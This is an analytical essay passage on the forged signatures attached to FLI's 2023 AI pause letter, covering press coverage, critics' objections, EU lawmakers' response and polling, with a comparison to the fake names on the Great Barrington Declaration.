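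These were mostly predictions, and it's hard to tell whether they came true. Three of the people falsely listed later criticised the letter or its proposal. LeCun did so when he denied signing. Gates told Reuters in early April that asking one group to pause would not solve the challenges, and Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. But they were objecting to the proposal, and presumably would have done so without the false signatures.

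Some journalists treated the forgeries as part of the controversy over the letter. Vice listed them among three causes of a "furor", along with signatories who had doubts and experts who disagreed with the letter. The Guardian's report on the backlash gave a similar list. In South Korea, Asia Business Daily relied on The Guardian's coverage and put the forgeries in its headline, *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

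Other journalists left out the false signatures. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* covers complaints about hype, the neglect of present harms, the signatories' motives and FLI's philosophy, but not the false names. A listener who posted in the forum said BBC Radio 4 led its 6 p.m. and midnight news with the letter and placed it second at 10 p.m., after King Charles's visit to Germany. This was apparently on 29 March, the day after the first forgeries. The BBC's editors evidently still considered the letter important, though that doesn't show that listeners trusted the list of signatories.

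### How much of the list was false?

The five known false names equal 0.45% of the about 1,100 names on display. The share at any one moment was smaller, because the five never all appeared at once. FLI had removed Gates's name by the evening of 28 March, and Ja Rule's appeared the next day.

Few readers, however, judge a list by its total. Suppose a reader recognised 15 of the genuine signatories, such as Musk, Wozniak and Harari, and all five false names. Of the 20 familiar names, 5 would be false, or 25%. If only two of the false names were on display, the share would be 2 out of 17, or about 12%. The number 15 is only an assumption, and an AI researcher would recognise many more names than a member of the public. But even for a reader who recognised 100 of the genuine signatories, almost 5% of the familiar names would be false, about ten times the share in the whole list.

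A small number of forgeries could attract a lot of attention because news articles name only a handful of signatories, and pranksters had forged the kind of name that journalists pick out. The damage was also easier to repair, because FLI and reporters could confirm a few dozen famous names much faster than a thousand obscure ones.

The 0.45% is also a minimum, because false entries in the names of less famous people may have gone unnoticed.

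### Objections that did not depend on the names

The main objections to the letter would have applied even if every signature had been genuine. The most detailed came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and effects on work were among the main risks of AI, but argued that in each case FLI had described a speculative version of the problem and ignored one already hurting people.

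FLI had warned that machines could flood the public with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is distributing the material, so writing it cheaply changes little. They worried more about people relying on AI systems that produce plausible but false statements. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41.

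On work, Narayanan and Kapoor accused FLI of "criti-hype", which means criticising a technology while exaggerating its power. FLI had cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, but they thought that tests designed for people revealed little about how useful a model would be in practice. They saw two harms that a pause on new models would not address: companies used artists' work without paying for it, and workers who filtered toxic material out of ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour.

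On safety, they pointed out that users had already got confidential details out of almost every chatbot on the market, and that hackers might do worse once people gave chatbots access to personal data. They also doubted that a pause could contain the technology, since a compressed language model could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection law.

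Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that the letter was "essentially misdirection" and that she would rather see more openness about training data and laws on where companies may use language models. Gebru found it ironic that FLI wanted to pause models more powerful than GPT-4 but had not addressed the many concerns about GPT-4 itself.

The charge of neglecting present harms is somewhat overstated, because FLI also asked for watermarks on synthetic material and liability for harm, both of which would apply to existing systems. But the false Altman signature has no bearing on whether the charge is fair.

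Some critics objected to people who really had signed. In an article carried by NPR, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, called it "deeply hypocritical" of Musk to sign, given how hard Tesla had fought against accountability for defective AI in its cars. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, complained that the letter contained no real proposals and that the people who signed it had been working on the issue for a decade. A reader who agreed with Grimmelmann would have trusted the letter less because Musk had signed it.

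*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative AI, summarizes criticisms of the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's later statement. It includes the accusation that prominent signatories wanted to shut out competitors, and reports that virtually all the critics thought the letters failed to deal adequately with AI's current effects on society. It does not list false signatures among the criticisms.

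### What lawmakers made of the letter

Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) replied to the letter that April in *A call to action on very powerful AI*. They came from five political groups and were all working on the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Two of them, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, led Parliament's work on it.

The twelve took note of a letter "co-signed by hundreds of academics, experts, and business leaders". They shared some of its concerns and agreed with what they called its core message, that the rapid development of powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. They also asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit.

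News of the forgeries was more than two weeks old by then, but the lawmakers did not mention them. They were already working on AI legislation and might have written something similar without the letter, but they are unlikely to have cited its co-signers if they thought the list was discredited. Their word "hundreds" suggests they were thinking of the experts and executives, most of whom FLI had approached itself, rather than the tens of thousands of names it had received by then.

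The lawmakers complained that some of the letter's statements were alarmist, and they did not endorse the pause. In Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*, Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that politicians needed to pay serious attention. Tegmark told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that he was "delighted" by the lawmakers' reply and that one of FLI's main goals had been to bring discussion of AI regulation into the mainstream.

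### What the polls measured

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov began the question by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one. It found that 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

The wording probably raised support, because it mentioned people in favour of a pause and nobody against. In a second poll, YouGov gave one group of respondents no background, told another only about the supporters, and told a third about both sides. Support ranged from 58% to 61% and was lowest in the group with no background. Mentioning the supporters therefore raised support by at most about three percentage points.

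Rethink Priorities, a research group associated with the effective altruism movement, surveyed 2,407 Americans and got a similar result, with 59% in favour of a pause. *Measuring the Machine* describes this as support for the letters, but the question was about a pause, and respondents learned only that "some" technology leaders had signed. The public seems to have liked the idea of a pause whether people heard about a thousand signatories, a few or none. If so, forged names can't have reduced support for the proposal much, although people could favour a pause and still distrust FLI's list.

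A smaller survey came closer to measuring trust in the letter itself. Wodecki (2023) reported in *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI* that the company Sortlist had questioned 550 people in six countries who had read the letter, and that a quarter of them trusted it more because Musk had signed it. A famous signature can evidently make a letter more persuasive, and a forged one presumably can too until someone exposes it. Wodecki gave no figure for readers who trusted the letter less because of Musk.

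None of these surveys mentioned the false signatures to respondents, so none measured how such signatures affect trust in an open letter. A pollster could measure this by showing two groups the same letter and telling only one group that some of the signatures were false.

### How later accounts treated the forgeries

By September 2023 the press had largely stopped mentioning the false names. In its article on the letter's six-month anniversary, The Guardian (2023) credited the letter with more than 30,000 signatories and did not mention that any had been false, even though it had reported the forgeries in the spring. It also accepted a much larger total than it had before, although nobody outside FLI had audited it.

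Tegmark told the newspaper that the letter had more impact than he expected and had made it socially acceptable to talk about the dangers of AI. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the British government's planned AI safety summit. As the letter's organiser, he had reason to call it a success, and the release of GPT-4 could have prompted much of this activity.

Eight prominent signatories, including Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Harari and Marcus, gave statements for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). Marcus wrote that he was "just as concerned now as I was then, if not more so". FLI chose whom to quote, and one of the eight, Jaan Tallinn, co-founded it. Still, the others had reputations to protect and could have declined if they had found the signature list embarrassing.

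The Future of Life Institute also left the forgeries out of its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, where it credited the letter with worldwide media coverage and more than 30,000 signatures.

The episode is easy to find in the news coverage from 2023. The early reports are still online, and TIME's article, last updated in November 2025, still includes its warning and the note about Altman's name.

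### The Great Barrington Declaration

The Great Barrington Declaration, an earlier open letter, also had false signatures. Three scientists published it in October 2020 to oppose COVID-19 lockdowns and call on governments to protect vulnerable people while everyone else built up immunity through infection. Ng reported in *Coronavirus*, an article for The Independent, that the declaration's public list of signatories included dozens of fake names, among them "Dr Person Fakename" and at least seven entries for Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients.

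According to its website, the declaration then had more than 16,000 signatures from scientists and medical practitioners. If "dozens" meant 50 and all of them were in that group, about 0.3% of the professional signatures were known fakes, close to the figure for the pause letter.

Ng wrote that the fakes cast doubt on the declaration's claimed support. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the three scientists, replied that they did "not have the resources to audit each signature". He pointed instead to the many messages he had received from doctors and scientists.

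The fake signatures on the herd immunity declaration do not seem to have put off people who were already sympathetic to it. Days after the fakes made the news, two officials cited the declaration on a call the White House convened, according to The Daily Beast's *White House cites herd immunity petition signed by fake experts*. The number of signatures also rose. Ng had reported about 159,000 from members of the public, and The Hill's *White House officials promote herd immunity declaration signed by fake names* soon gave a figure of 445,902, though this came from the same poorly checked list.

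Some supporters saw the fakes as sabotage. The Washington Examiner (2020) quoted a tweet in which the journalist Isabel Oakeshott accused "pro lockdown fanatics" of adding them to discredit the declaration. She offered no evidence in the tweet. A London School of Economics commentary complained that most of the attention had gone to the signatories' credentials and too little to the free-market lobby group that organised the declaration.

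False signatures were harder for the declaration's organisers to fix than for FLI. Many of the declaration's false names were jokes hidden among thousands of doctors and scientists whom few readers would recognise, so they cast doubt on the total number of signatures. The organisers could have confirmed that total only by checking everyone. The known forgeries on the pause letter used famous people's names. FLI could contact the famous people on its list within days, and anyone wrongly listed could say so publicly, as LeCun did.
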